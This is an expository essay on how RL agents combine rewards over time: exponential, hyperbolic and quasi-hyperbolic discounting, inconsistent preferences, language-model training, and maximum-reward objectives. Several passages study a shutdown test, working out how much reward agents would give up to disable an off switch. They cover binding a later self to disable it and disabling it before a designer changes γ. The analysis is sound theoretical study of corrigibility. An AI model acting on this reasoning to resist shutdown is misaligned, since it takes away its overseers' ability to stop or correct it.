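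Discounting doesn't always prevent procrastination. In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, with the altered rewards, an agent at the means state can collect 50 at every step or move on to a goal worth 1,000. At γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500, while moving on is worth at least 50 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 950, so the agent moves on to the goal. At γ = 0.99, the agent is more patient, but staying is worth 5,000 and repeatedly cycling through the goal is worth only about 2,050, so it never reaches the goal.

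On the gambling test, the steady plan is worth 4 + 4γ + 4γ², and the risky plan is worth 4.5 for any γ because its only possible reward comes at the first step. The agent prefers the steady plan unless γ is below about 0.11. Below that value it gambles by the definition used here, but it isn't attracted to risk, since it would give up the steady plan just as readily for a certain 4.5 at the first step.

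If the agent leaves the switch alone, its return is 1, whether its rewards then end or continue as zeros. If it disables the switch, its return is 1 − c + γ + γ² + …, or 1 − c + γ/(1 − γ), so it accepts any c up to γ/(1 − γ), which is the effective horizon minus one. This limit grows steeply as γ approaches 1, and an agent with γ = 0.99 will give up to 99 steps' worth of reward. If each later step were worth m instead of 1, the limit would be m times as high. If the switch worked only one time in a hundred, the limit would be a hundredth as high, so at γ = 0.99 the agent would still give up 0.99 to remove a 1% chance of shutdown. At γ = 0 it gives up nothing to disable the switch, which is the appeal of extreme short-sightedness as a safety design.

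A low γ makes survival matter less to the agent because it reduces the weight of everything in the future, including damage. A loss of 1,000 a hundred steps away has a present weight of 1,000 × γ¹⁰⁰. At γ = 0.9 that is less than 0.03, so the agent would accept the loss for an extra 0.03 now. At γ = 0.99 it would need at least 366. But raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 also makes the agent willing to give up eleven times as much reward to avoid shutdown.

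### When impatience outweighs growth

In the hoarding test, a unit of stock kept for one step becomes 1.05 units, and the reward from spending them is discounted by γ, so each step of waiting multiplies the unit's contribution to the return by 1.05γ. The agent spends all 105 units immediately if this factor is below 1, but when γ is greater than about 0.952, the factor is above 1 and each extra step of waiting raises the return. At γ = 0.99, spending everything after a hundred steps has a discounted value of about 5,050, compared with 105 for spending it immediately and 500 for spending 5 units per step forever.

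Above the threshold, the agent saves forever, as it does without discounting. The guarantee that every plan has a finite score fails here because the possible rewards grow without limit. Bleichrodt and colleagues discuss a similar case, where the discounted sum stays finite only if impatience outweighs the growth of utility.

The result changes if each extra unit spent brings less reward than the one before. Let the reward be the logarithm of spending, so that doubling any amount adds the same reward. Suppose the agent spends a share s of its stock W now and follows its best plan afterwards. If it entered the next step with 1% more stock, it could spend 1% more at every later step. This would add the same amount, log 1.01, to each later reward, and those rewards have a combined weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). The part of the return that depends on s is therefore

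log s + (γ/(1 − γ)) · log(1 − s).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/s = γ/((1 − γ)(1 − s)), so s = 1 − γ. The 5% growth doesn't affect this share because it multiplies the stock by the same number whatever s is, which only adds a constant to the return.

An agent with γ = 0.9 spends a tenth of its stock at each step, 10.5 units at the first, and the stock shrinks by 5.5% per step. With γ = 0.99 it spends a hundredth, 1.05 units at the first step, and the stock grows by almost 4% per step. Both agents eventually turn every original unit into reward, even the second, which looks like a hoarder because its stock grows forever. Step n uses up a share (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹ of the original units, together with everything they have earned, and these shares add up to 1. By contrast, with γ = 0.99 and the same growth, the agent whose reward equals its spending never spends anything.

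Ramsey found the same threshold in continuous time. If the interest rate is higher than the discount rate, people save and their consumption rises towards Bliss, the highest attainable level of enjoyment. If it is lower, they run down their capital, borrow what they can and end up close to subsistence. He also considered families that live forever and differ only in their discount rates. In equilibrium, society splits into a thrifty class that enjoys Bliss and an improvident class at the subsistence level.

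### Is it wrong to discount the future?

People may value a future benefit less because it might never arrive, because those who receive it may be richer and need it less, or merely because it comes later, which is called pure time preference. Economists who evaluate public projects often combine the last two reasons in the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate on consumption, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A γ applied to rewards corresponds to δ, provided the rewards already measure what matters.

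Ramsey thought pure time preference came "merely from the weakness of the imagination". The basic objection is that curing a headache is worth the same in any year. Greaves also describes an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, and would be slightly better off in the next, while everyone else would be equally well off either way. With a positive rate of pure time preference, the later life can count as worse, even though it is better for Sarah and worse for nobody.

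Another objection is that exponential discounting can lead an agent to make choices it will predictably regret. In an example from Greaves, Ben discounts future doughnuts by 60% per day but counts past and present ones equally. On Monday he can choose one doughnut on Tuesday or two on Wednesday. The first option is worth 0.4 to him and the second 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, so he chooses Tuesday. On Wednesday he thinks two doughnuts would have been better, as he could have predicted. Ben never departs from his plan, so this problem is milder than the inconsistency that non-constant rates produce. Extending the same exponential weights into the past would remove the regret, but would imply that deaths long ago were worse than deaths today.

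One reply is that morality allows people to favour those close to them, which may include people close in time. Mogensen suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate because they have neglected such reasons. Critics answer that being permitted to favour someone doesn't make that person's welfare more valuable, so the permission belongs in a separate principle rather than in the discount rate.

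Another reply is that impartiality demands too much. Greaves reports a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which a zero rate requires people to save more than two thirds of their income, for descendants who will already be richer. This objection is weaker if η is high enough, because extra consumption then loses value so quickly that even an impartial planner saves much less. A third argument is that people discount their own future, and a democratic government should respect that. This assumes that the preferences of people alive now should decide what happens to people who aren't yet alive.

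The argument for discounting based on endless sequences is the closest to Koopmans's conditions. Without discounting, as HET Website points out, a planner could justify destroying one generation for a tiny gain to every later one. Discounting limits what a permanent gain can justify. At γ = 0.999, an extra 0.001 at every later step is worth just under 1. But Greaves cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's answer that any positive rate solves the technical problem. So this argument can't justify a rate of 1% a year, and a tiny rate would still allow enormous sacrifices.

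### Discount factors in language-model training

Designers of reinforcement learning systems also have to choose γ, and for language models they usually set it to 1, which means no discounting. The model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token counts as a step. The reward usually comes at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that γ is commonly 1 because every response has a finite length, and *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also describes γ = 1 as common practice.

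*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives another reason to use γ = 1, which is to avoid penalising long responses relative to short ones. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer after a thousand tokens would be worth about 0.00004 times its undiscounted value. The effective horizon would be 100 steps, which is long for many tasks but covers only a short paragraph of text.

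Some researchers use the penalty deliberately. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) discounted the reward for a correct answer by the number of reasoning tokens, but not the reward for correct formatting. This can shorten responses without reducing accuracy. If a policy succeeds with probability p, and its successful responses take L steps on average, its expected return is approximately p(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)) when γ is close to 1. Length then only breaks ties between equally accurate policies. The researchers proved that a Blackwell optimal policy, one that is best for every γ close enough to 1, has the shortest successful responses among the most accurate policies.

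If γ is too low, a quick guess can beat a careful answer. Suppose a model can answer in 100 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or in 1,100 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The longer answer has the higher return only if γ¹⁰⁰⁰ is greater than 8/9, which means γ must be above about 0.99988. In experiments on several sets of mathematics problems, Ayoub and colleagues used discounting to shorten the average response substantially while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training. They also found that accuracy falls once responses become shorter than a threshold that depends on the problem and the model.

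*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the same danger. When the researchers lowered the discount factor on the correctness reward, the model switched approaches more often and quickly abandoned any that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. Performance fell if the factor was too low. A low factor worked better for the repetition penalty because it tied the penalty to the tokens that caused the repetition, so the researchers gave each kind of reward its own discount factor.

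When a whole turn of a conversation counts as one step, a lower γ is less drastic. *GEM* (2025), which provides training environments for language-model agents, includes an experiment in which a model had to guess a number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model learned whether the number was higher or lower. Training with lower values of γ reduced the number of turns and moved the model towards binary search, the best strategy, which halves the remaining range with each guess.

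## Discounting that changes its mind

An exponential discounter that plans to do something next month will still want to do it when next month comes, unless it learns something new. Most other kinds of discounting don't have this property. Suppose an agent weights a reward d days away by 1/(1 + d), which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting, and can have either $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. Today the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately and worth 100, while the $110 is still a day away and worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people reverse their preferences in the same way.

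### Delays and calendar dates

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) asked when people who are free to reconsider a plan will stick to it if everything turns out as they expected. The answer depends on why they weight one date differently from another. In his example, Strotz may give a certain weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday or because it is some months away. Only the weight based on the delay changes as the date approaches.

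If the agent choosing between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31 fixes its weights by calendar date, at 1/31 for day 30 and 1/32 for day 31, it keeps its plan to wait for the $110. When day 30 arrives, the $100 is still worth 3.2 and the $110 is still worth 3.4. The same is true of any weights fixed by date, whether they rise, fall or vary irregularly.

Strotz proved that if the weights depend only on delay, people will confirm their earlier plans only if the weights are exponential. The ratio between the weights of two neighbouring dates has to stay the same as those dates approach, as in Koopmans's stationarity condition.

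Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to agents whose discounting changes with age, so that they have a separate list of weights at every step. They proved that such an agent is time-consistent exactly when each list is proportional to the original one over the steps that remain. Suppose that at step 1 the agent gives steps 1 to 4 the weights 8, 4, 3 and 1. At step 2, it can use 4, 3, 1 or 8, 6, 2 for the remaining steps, but not 8, 4, 3. That last list gives step 3 half the weight of step 2, while the original list gave it three quarters. If offered a reward of 1 at step 2 or 1.5 at step 3, the agent would plan at step 1 to take the later reward, then switch to the earlier one at step 2.

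### Writing a report too late

Economists usually study this behaviour with a simpler formula than the hyperbolic one. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) takes it from a 1968 model of how much one generation cares about the next. At step t, the agent scores its rewards as

rₜ + β(γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …),

where β is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 1 this is the ordinary discounted sum. A lower β produces present bias, which is extra weight on the present compared with every later step. Laibson calls the formula quasi-hyperbolic because the weights drop sharply after the present step and more gently after that. Today the agent gives the step after next γ times the weight of the next step. Once the next step arrives, the ratio becomes βγ, so the agent is inconsistent.

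*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) applies this discounting to a person who has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film at the cinema. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice. The person weights everything after the current week by β = 1/2, and there is no other discounting (γ = 1).

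A consistent agent, with β = 1, writes the report in week one, when the cost is lowest. A biased agent's choice depends on whether it foresees its bias. A naive agent expects to be consistent from next week onwards, so it compares the present cost with half of the lowest later cost. A sophisticated agent knows that it will still be biased, so it works backwards from the deadline to find out when it would write the report if it waited.

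| Week | Cost of writing now | Naive agent's view of waiting | Sophisticated agent's view of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Half of 5 is 2.5, so it waits | It would write in week 2, and half of 5 is 2.5, so it waits |
| 2 | 5 | Half of 8 is 4, so it waits | It would write in week 4, and half of 13 is 6.5, so it writes |
| 3 | 8 | Half of 13 is 6.5, so it waits | Half of 13 is 6.5, so it would wait |
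| 4 | 13 | It has to write | It would have to write |

The naive agent writes in week four and misses the best film. This is procrastination by the definition used here, because in week one the agent ranked writing in week four last. The sophisticated agent delays once, which is not procrastination by that definition, because its week-one ranking favours the delay (2.5 for waiting against 3 for writing immediately). O'Donoghue and Rabin still call it procrastination, because they judge by a long-run ranking that leaves out present bias.

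Foresight can also make things worse. Suppose the person instead has a coupon for one of the four films, so the reward is immediate. A consistent agent waits for the best film, worth 13. A naive agent plans to do the same but gives in during week three, when 8 now beats half of 13. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so in week two it would take 5 rather than wait for half of 8. It foresees that too, so in week one it takes the worst film, worth 3, rather than wait for half of 5.

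Present bias also leads to overspending. Take the agent from the previous section whose reward is the logarithm of what it spends from a growing stock. With γ = 0.99 and no bias, it spends 1% of its stock at each step. With β = 1/2, the best share to spend now is 1/(1 + βγ/(1 − γ)), or about 2%, while the best share at every later step is still 1%. At each step, the agent plans to cut its spending to 1% from the next step on, but it never does. Strotz calls such a person a spendthrift. But present bias doesn't make the agent seek risk, because its score is still a weighted sum of rewards. In the gambling test at γ = 0.99, it prefers the risky plan only if β is below about 0.06, and then only because the plan's one possible reward comes first.

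### Small biases and large losses

Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991) explains the same behaviour psychologically. Costs due today are salient, so they seem larger than they would under the person's true preferences. Each day the person mistakenly puts the task off, expecting to do it tomorrow. Laibson notes that this is mathematically the quasi-hyperbolic formula with γ = 1 and an agent that doesn't foresee its bias.

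Akerlof's main point is that many small mistakes can add up to a large one. Suppose a task costs 100 today and each day of delay adds 1 to the cost. With β = 0.98, doing it tomorrow seems to cost 0.98 × 101, or about 99, so a naive agent waits. The same comparison favours waiting on every later day, and after a year the task costs 465. A sophisticated agent with the same bias waits at most two days, because waiting three would seem to cost 0.98 × 103, or about 101. O'Donoghue and Rabin found more generally that when costs are immediate, even a tiny bias can severely harm naive people but only slightly harm sophisticated ones. When rewards are immediate, sophisticated people are the ones who can suffer severely.

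Human present bias now looks weaker than in the example, where β is 1/2. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at about 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards, such as food or effort. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a bachelor's thesis covering 130 studies, puts the corrected average between 0.95 and 0.99.

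Choices about money are also poor evidence of how people value time. Someone who can save or borrow doesn't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives, so they should take whichever payment is worth most. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found almost the same hyperbolic pattern in tasks with similar calculations but no delay. Much of the pattern may therefore arise because people find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth. The evidence for present bias about effort and consumption is stronger, and Akerlof's argument needs only a small bias.

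### A look-ahead that moves with the agent

Many programs plan by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. In Hutter's framework for general discounting, such an agent gives a weight of 1 to each of H steps, starting with the present one, and 0 to all later steps. At the next step, this window moves forward by one. These weights depend on delay and aren't exponential, so by Strotz's result the agent is inconsistent.

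Lattimore and Hutter show how badly this can turn out in an example with the same rewards as the project, which gives a reward of n/(n + 1) if handed in at step n. Let H be 2. At step 1 the agent can hand in the project for 1/2 or wait until step 2 for 2/3, so it waits. At step 2 it can get 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. The same happens at every later step, so the agent never hands in the project and its reward is always 0. A longer window doesn't help. With H = 100, the agent plans at step 1 to hand in the project at step 100, and at step 2 it plans to hand it in at step 101.

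An agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps starts with the same weights and the same plan as one with a moving window, but it hands in the project at step 100 because its last step doesn't move. The moving window also differs from the undiscounted sum, under which an agent can polish forever without changing its ranking. With a moving window, there is a best date to hand in the project at every step, but that date keeps getting later.

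In the hoarding test, an agent with a ten-step window plans to let its 105 units grow to about 163 and spend them at the end of the window. Because that end never comes, it never turns its growing stock into reward. Strotz noted in passing that weights that rise with delay would produce a similar miser, who keeps saving for a purchase and postponing it. In the shutdown test, an agent with a moving window will always give up as much as H − 1 to disable the switch, while an agent with a fixed lifetime will give up less and less as its last step approaches, and nothing at the end.

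Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter observe that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble. They suggest that few games reward waiting the way the project does. They also prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little. Judged by its original ranking, its loss is limited by the total change in its weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors in γ therefore can't cause a disaster, and neither can cutting off an exponential discounter's view of the future far enough ahead. An agent with γ = 0.9 that looks only ten steps ahead still hands in the project at step 3, as it would with an unlimited view.

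An agent that knows about its moving window can treat its later selves as other players in a game. With H = 2, exactly two patterns are stable, handing in the project at every odd step or at every even step. If the next self will hand it in, the present self does better to wait. Otherwise, the present self sees no later reward within its window and should hand in the project now. The odd pattern gives a reward of 1/2 at step 1, and the even pattern gives 2/3 at step 2. The method doesn't determine which pattern the agent follows, which Lattimore and Hutter consider another reason to use consistent weights.

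### Two consistent goals that combine badly

An agent can be inconsistent even if it discounts each of its goals exponentially. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. At each step the agent either works or plays. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

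| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always work | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever, since play is worth more than work at the present step (0.5 against 0.3) but less at the next (0.25 against 0.27). But the agent restarts its discounting at the next step, so play is again worth 0.5 against 0.3. It plays again, still intending to work from the following step. It therefore plays at every step, which is the worst of the four plans.

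Strotz's result explains why. If a reward counted towards both goals, its combined weight would be 1 + 1 = 2 now, 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 at the next step and 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06 at the step after that. The weight falls to 70% of its value over the first step and to about 76% over the second, so the combination isn't exponential even though both parts are.

Pitis proved that no choice of fixed weights for the goals solves the problem in general. Suppose the combined preferences maximise an expected value, are time-consistent, and rank two plans equally whenever the plans score equally on every goal. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then requires the combined score to be a weighted sum of the separate scores, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Delaying a plan by one step multiplies the separate scores by their own discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, but time-consistency requires a single factor γ for the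 combined score. So w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ, which is possible only if γ₁ and γ₂ are equal or one of the weights is zero.

The remedy is to carry the weights over from one step to the next. After the first step, the agent multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. Playing again is then worth 0.25 and working 0.27, so the agent works, and the relative gap widens at every later step. The agent has to remember one extra number for each goal. The reward for playing is no longer Markovian, because it depends on what has happened before as well as on the original state and action. In this example the extra numbers depend only on how many steps have passed, so the remedy amounts to fixing the weights by calendar date.

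Under this solution, the ranking at the first step determines all later choices. Pitis objects that preferences change, and that people alive now shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. One compromise is to reset the weights every N steps, so the agent plays once every N steps. Another, called historical discounting, gradually reduces the influence of past weights.

Pitis tested historical discounting on an agent whose preferences shift over ten steps towards occasional play. When nine tenths of the old weights carried over at each step, the best plan was to play once, work for 14 steps and then play every tenth step. Judged by the agent's preferences at the first step, this plan was worth 3.105, compared with 3.2 for a permanent commitment and 2.635 for deciding again at every step.

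Some researchers have trained a language model with one discount factor for correct answers and another for repetition, which combines goals in a similar way. The model can't postpone anything forever because its responses have limited length, but the training can still favour different trade-offs at different points in a response.

### Binding a later self

Strotz described two strategies for people who foresee their own inconsistency. One is to choose the best of the plans they will actually follow, as the sophisticated agent does with its report. The other is to precommit, by removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz had his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. Laibson argues that pensions, houses and other assets that are hard to sell quickly serve the same purpose. In his model,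 the proceeds of a sale arrive one period late, so the owner cannot spend them on impulse.

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take a safe option now, which it scores at 8, or continue towards an outcome it scores at 9. If it continues, its next self will prefer a different outcome, which the present self scores at only 5. Without a way to bind its next self, the agent takes the safe option, so it would give up as much as 1 point for the ability to commit.

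This gives a sophisticated agent a reason to interfere with its own later choices about shutdown. Suppose an agent with β = 1/2 and γ = 0.99 earns 1 unit of reward per step, and a switch will stop it after step 10 unless it gives up 60 units at step 10 to disable the switch. At step 1, both the sacrifice and the benefit lie in the future, so β reduces them equally, and the agent wants its later self to disable the switch even if that means giving up as much as 99 units. At step 10 the sacrifice is immediate but the benefit isn't, so the limit falls to 49.5 and the agent lets the switch stop it. If it foresees this at step 1, it will give up as much as about 17.8 units for a device that will disable the switch at step 10 and take the 60 units then. A naive agent wouldn't want the device, because it expects to disable the switch anyway.

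People seldom pay for commitments that bring no other benefit. Strotz thought this was because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and value the freedom to change course. An artificial agent that is uncertain about its future has the same reason to keep its options open. A time-consistent agent with a best plan has no need to bind itself, because its later self will carry out the plan.

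A consistent agent's incentives are different if it expects its discounting to change. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that knows it will soon become short-sighted may benefit from giving up reward to commit itself beforehand. If a designer plans to lower γ from 0.99 to 0.9 before step 10, the agent can predict that the most reward it would give up to disable the switch will fall from 99 to 9. If disabling the switch means giving up 60, the agent has an incentive to bind its later self, or to disable the switch before the designer lowers γ.

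## The maximum over time

When a designer needs only one good result, the largest reward in a sequence can be a better score than the sum. A chemist looks for one effective molecule, and a robot sent to a place needs to reach it only once. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* also mentions searching for the formula that best fits some data and for places to store carbon dioxide.

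The paper compares the two scores on a grid of gold mines, 3 squares high and 12 wide. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, has eleven moves and can empty each mine once. The bottom row offers a total of 27.5, with no mine worth more than 6. The top row offers 26.8, including a mine worth 9. In ten runs, an algorithm that learned to maximise the sum always settled on the bottom row, and one that learned to maximise the largest reward always settled on the top row.

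In the paper's drug-discovery experiment, the agent builds a molecule through a chain of simulated reactions, and the best product may appear in the middle of the chain. Switching from the sum to the maximum raised the best predicted scores against three HIV targets only slightly, from 7.89 to 7.97, from 7.55 to 7.67, and from 9.05 to 9.20. The best score for general drug-likeness stayed at 0.948.

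### Remembering the best result so far

If nothing is left to chance, the discounted maximum from step t onwards, Gₜ, follows a simple recursion:

Gₜ = max(rₜ, γGₜ₊₁).

This is the recursion for the discounted sum, with the maximum in place of addition. It is not enough when outcomes are random, because the best action can then depend on rewards the agent has already received. In the earlier example, an agent that already had a reward of 6 should toss the wild coin (12 or 0), which gives an expected maximum of 9. An agent with no earlier reward should toss the mild coin (9 or 7), which gives an expected maximum of 8, compared with 6 for the wild coin. In general, the wild coin is better if the agent's record, its best reward so far, is between 4 and 12.

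An agent that forgets its record is therefore inconsistent over time. Before the first step it plans to toss the wild coin, but when the moment comes it prefers the mild one. Veviurko and colleagues solve this by adding the record, y, to the description of the state. Let V(s, y) be the highest expected final maximum for an agent in state s with record y. Then

V(s, y) = γ · max over actions of E[V(s′, y′)], with y′ = max(y, r)/γ,

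where r is the reward the action brings and s′ is the next state. When no steps remain, V(s, y) is simply y. Dividing by γ restates the record in the next step's terms. At γ = 0.9, a record of 6 becomes 6.67, because a reward at the next step has to exceed 6.67 to beat it. Keeping the record also makes it possible to rewrite the maximum as a sum of improvements on the record.

The two earlier learning rules lacked this extra number. As Tang and colleagues explain, the 2006 rule by Quah and Quek swapped the expectation and the maximum, so it in effect maximised the largest *expected* reward. It scores a guaranteed 6 and a toss of the wild coin at 6, in either order. The 2020 rule in *Maximum Reward Formulation* gives the right answer, 9, if the toss comes first, because it compares each outcome with the 6 that follows. If the 6 comes first, the rule averages the toss before comparing, so it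 gives 6.

In *MaxCode*, Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a language model that repeatedly revises a program to make it faster. They gave the model its best result so far, along with another model's critique of its latest attempt. On one set of programs for graphics processors, the median best speedup rose from 2.49 to 3.17 times. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving the model its best result, because the critique was also new.

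### Learning to reach a goal

A good policy can also be easier to learn under the maximum than under the sum. Veviurko and colleagues tested this on a chain of five states. Entering the last state gives a reward of 1, entering a state in the middle gives a smaller reward, and all other moves give 0. Under both the sum and the maximum, the best policy is to go to the end and stay there. But when the algorithm rarely saw the moves into the last state, it found this policy much faster with the maximum. The estimated value of staying in the middle equals the reward for doing so under the maximum, but under the sum it keeps changing as the algorithm adds more future rewards.

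Their next environment was a maze in which the agent had 1,000 steps to roll a ball to a goal. Rewards along the way increased towards the goal, and the researchers varied their spacing from every cell to every fourth cell. Two standard algorithms, adapted to the maximum, worked at every spacing. When the spacing was wide, the original versions tended to settle at a rewarded cell short of the goal. When the researchers replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, their algorithm still solved the maze, while the 2020 rule was very inconsistent. In two harder tasks, a robot arm had to push or slide a puck to a target within 100 steps. One algorithm learned both tasks with the maximum but neither with the sum.

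The maze and robot experiments count a run as a success if the agent reaches the goal at any time, which is close to what the maximum measures. They are therefore weaker evidence about tasks in which the agent also has to behave well before or after reaching the goal.

The maximum also removes the trap in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, where the means state gives a reward of 50 per step and the goal state gives 1,000. At γ = 0.99, an agent that sums its rewards stays in the means state forever. An agent that uses the discounted maximum goes straight to the goal, because the goal is worth 990 and a second reward of 50 adds nothing to the first.

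Training on the maximum isn't always the best way to get one excellent result, though. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write programs for graphics processors and revise them over several turns. They credited each turn with either the discounted sum or the discounted maximum of the scores from that turn onwards, and judged each run by its fastest correct program. Over eight turns, the sum with γ = 0.4 improved most, while the maximum with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. The sum rewards producing several good programs, which may give later turns more to build on.

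### Why the maximum encourages gambling

If the record is y and the next reward is x, the new record is max(y, x). This is flat in x up to y and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex. Replacing a certain x with equal chances of x + d and x − d can therefore never lower the expected record. With a record of 6, a certain reward of 5 leaves the record at 6. A fair coin flip between 10 and 0 raises the expected record to 8, because the record either rises to 10 or stays at 6.

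This holds only if the coin is independent of the agent's other rewards. Suppose one step gives 10 or 0 with equal probability and another gives a certain 5, so the expected maximum is 7.5. Replacing the 5 with a bet that pays 10 exactly when the other step does lowers the expected maximum to 5, while a bet that pays 10 exactly when the other step gives 0 raises it to 10. The agent does best with bets that succeed in different circumstances.

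In the gambling test, the steady plan has a total of 12 and a maximum of 4. The risky plan averages 4.5 on both measures. The agent takes the risky plan, which raises its expected maximum by 0.5 but lowers its expected total by 7.5. It would do the same if every losing run also included a reward of −1,000, since the maximum of that run would still be 0. Discounting doesn't change the choice, because both plans reach their maximum at the first step.

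More attempts make unlikely successes more attractive. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2026) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses one of several random sources to draw from and whose score is its largest draw. The best source is the one with the heaviest tail, meaning that its chance of very large values shrinks most slowly, and such a source often has a small mean. If the chance of a draw exceeding a large x is about C/x^α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail, then the expected maximum of n draws is about (Cn)^(1/α) · Γ(1 − 1/α). The last factor depends only on α.

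Suppose one source exceeds x with probability 81/x⁴, for x above 3, and another does so with probability 1/x², for x above 1. The first has a mean of 4 and the second a mean of 2. Over ten draws, the first has the higher expected maximum, about 6.5 compared with 5.6. Over a hundred draws, the second does, with about 18 compared with 12. An agent with a longer horizon may therefore prefer a source that is worse on average.

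Risk can be attractive even if each attempt costs something. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a company that can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone is worth 19.7. If the company can try both, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9, because the company can skip alpha if omega succeeds and still develop alpha if omega fails.

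Weitzman proved that the best order depends on one number for each option, its reservation price, which is the record at which trying the option and leaving it alone are equally good. The searcher tries options in order from the highest price to the lowest, and stops when the record exceeds the price of every option left. If an option costs c, gives R with probability p and otherwise gives nothing, its price without discounting is R − c/p. At a cost of 1, a 50% chance of 20 has a price of 18, while a 10% chance of 100 has a price of 90, although both average 10.

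Some designers want an agent to gamble in this way. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on one problem at a time, with 512 attempts at each of 50 training steps, and kept only the best solution. They argue that training for the average reward can lead a model to settle for safe solutions. Their objective instead uses the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is an attempt's reward. Dividing this by β gives the certain reward that would be equally good. For an attempt with equal chances of a reward of 9 or 0, that is close to 4.5 when β is tiny, about 8.3 when β is 1, and close to 9 when β is large. On one graphics processor, their best program for a competition task ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. Gambling suits this task because a failed attempt wastes only computing time,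 but the maximum would also ignore any damage if failed attempts did some.

### Shutdown before and after the peak

If shutdown ends the list of rewards, running for longer can never lower the maximum. The agent has no reason to stop, even if all its later rewards would be negative, but it has a reason to continue only while it could still get a reward higher than any so far. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change this, although it can change when a summing agent prefers to stop. If zeros follow shutdown instead, an agent whose rewards are all negative does better to shut down, because zero is higher than any of them.

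In the shutdown test, the agent's maximum is 1 whether or not it disables the switch, so both choices are optimal. This holds however large c is, because disabling the switch lowers only the first reward, and the later rewards are still 1. With any discounting, leaving the switch alone is better, because disabling it gives a maximum of 1 − c or γ, whichever is larger, and this is below 1 for every positive c.

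But if a later step would bring a reward of 5, disabling the switch raises the undiscounted maximum from 1 to 5, so the agent will accept any c, even 1,000. If the reward of 5 has only a 10% chance and the other later steps give 0, the agent risks losing its present reward of 1, so it accepts a c of at most about 0.44. If it already has a record of 1 from an earlier step, though, it will again accept any c. An agent that could still beat its record may therefore give up far more to avoid shutdown than one that sums its rewards, which would weigh the loss against the gain.

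Once the agent has received the highest reward it could ever get, every policy has the same score. The agent no longer has a reason to resist shutdown, but it has no reason to avoid harm either. It is also indifferent to harm on the way to the peak. In the grid of gold mines, most squares in the middle row give a reward of −8. A route along that row also reaches the mine worth 9 in eleven moves. Its total reward is −64, compared with 26.8 for the top row, but both routes have the same maximum.

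The agent's route depends on how its algorithm breaks ties. A designer could break them by the sum of rewards, so that harm counts when routes have the same maximum. Ending the run at the peak would prevent harm after the peak, but not before it. Neither remedy is enough if rewards have no upper limit, because a higher reward may always be possible.

### Saving for a single spend

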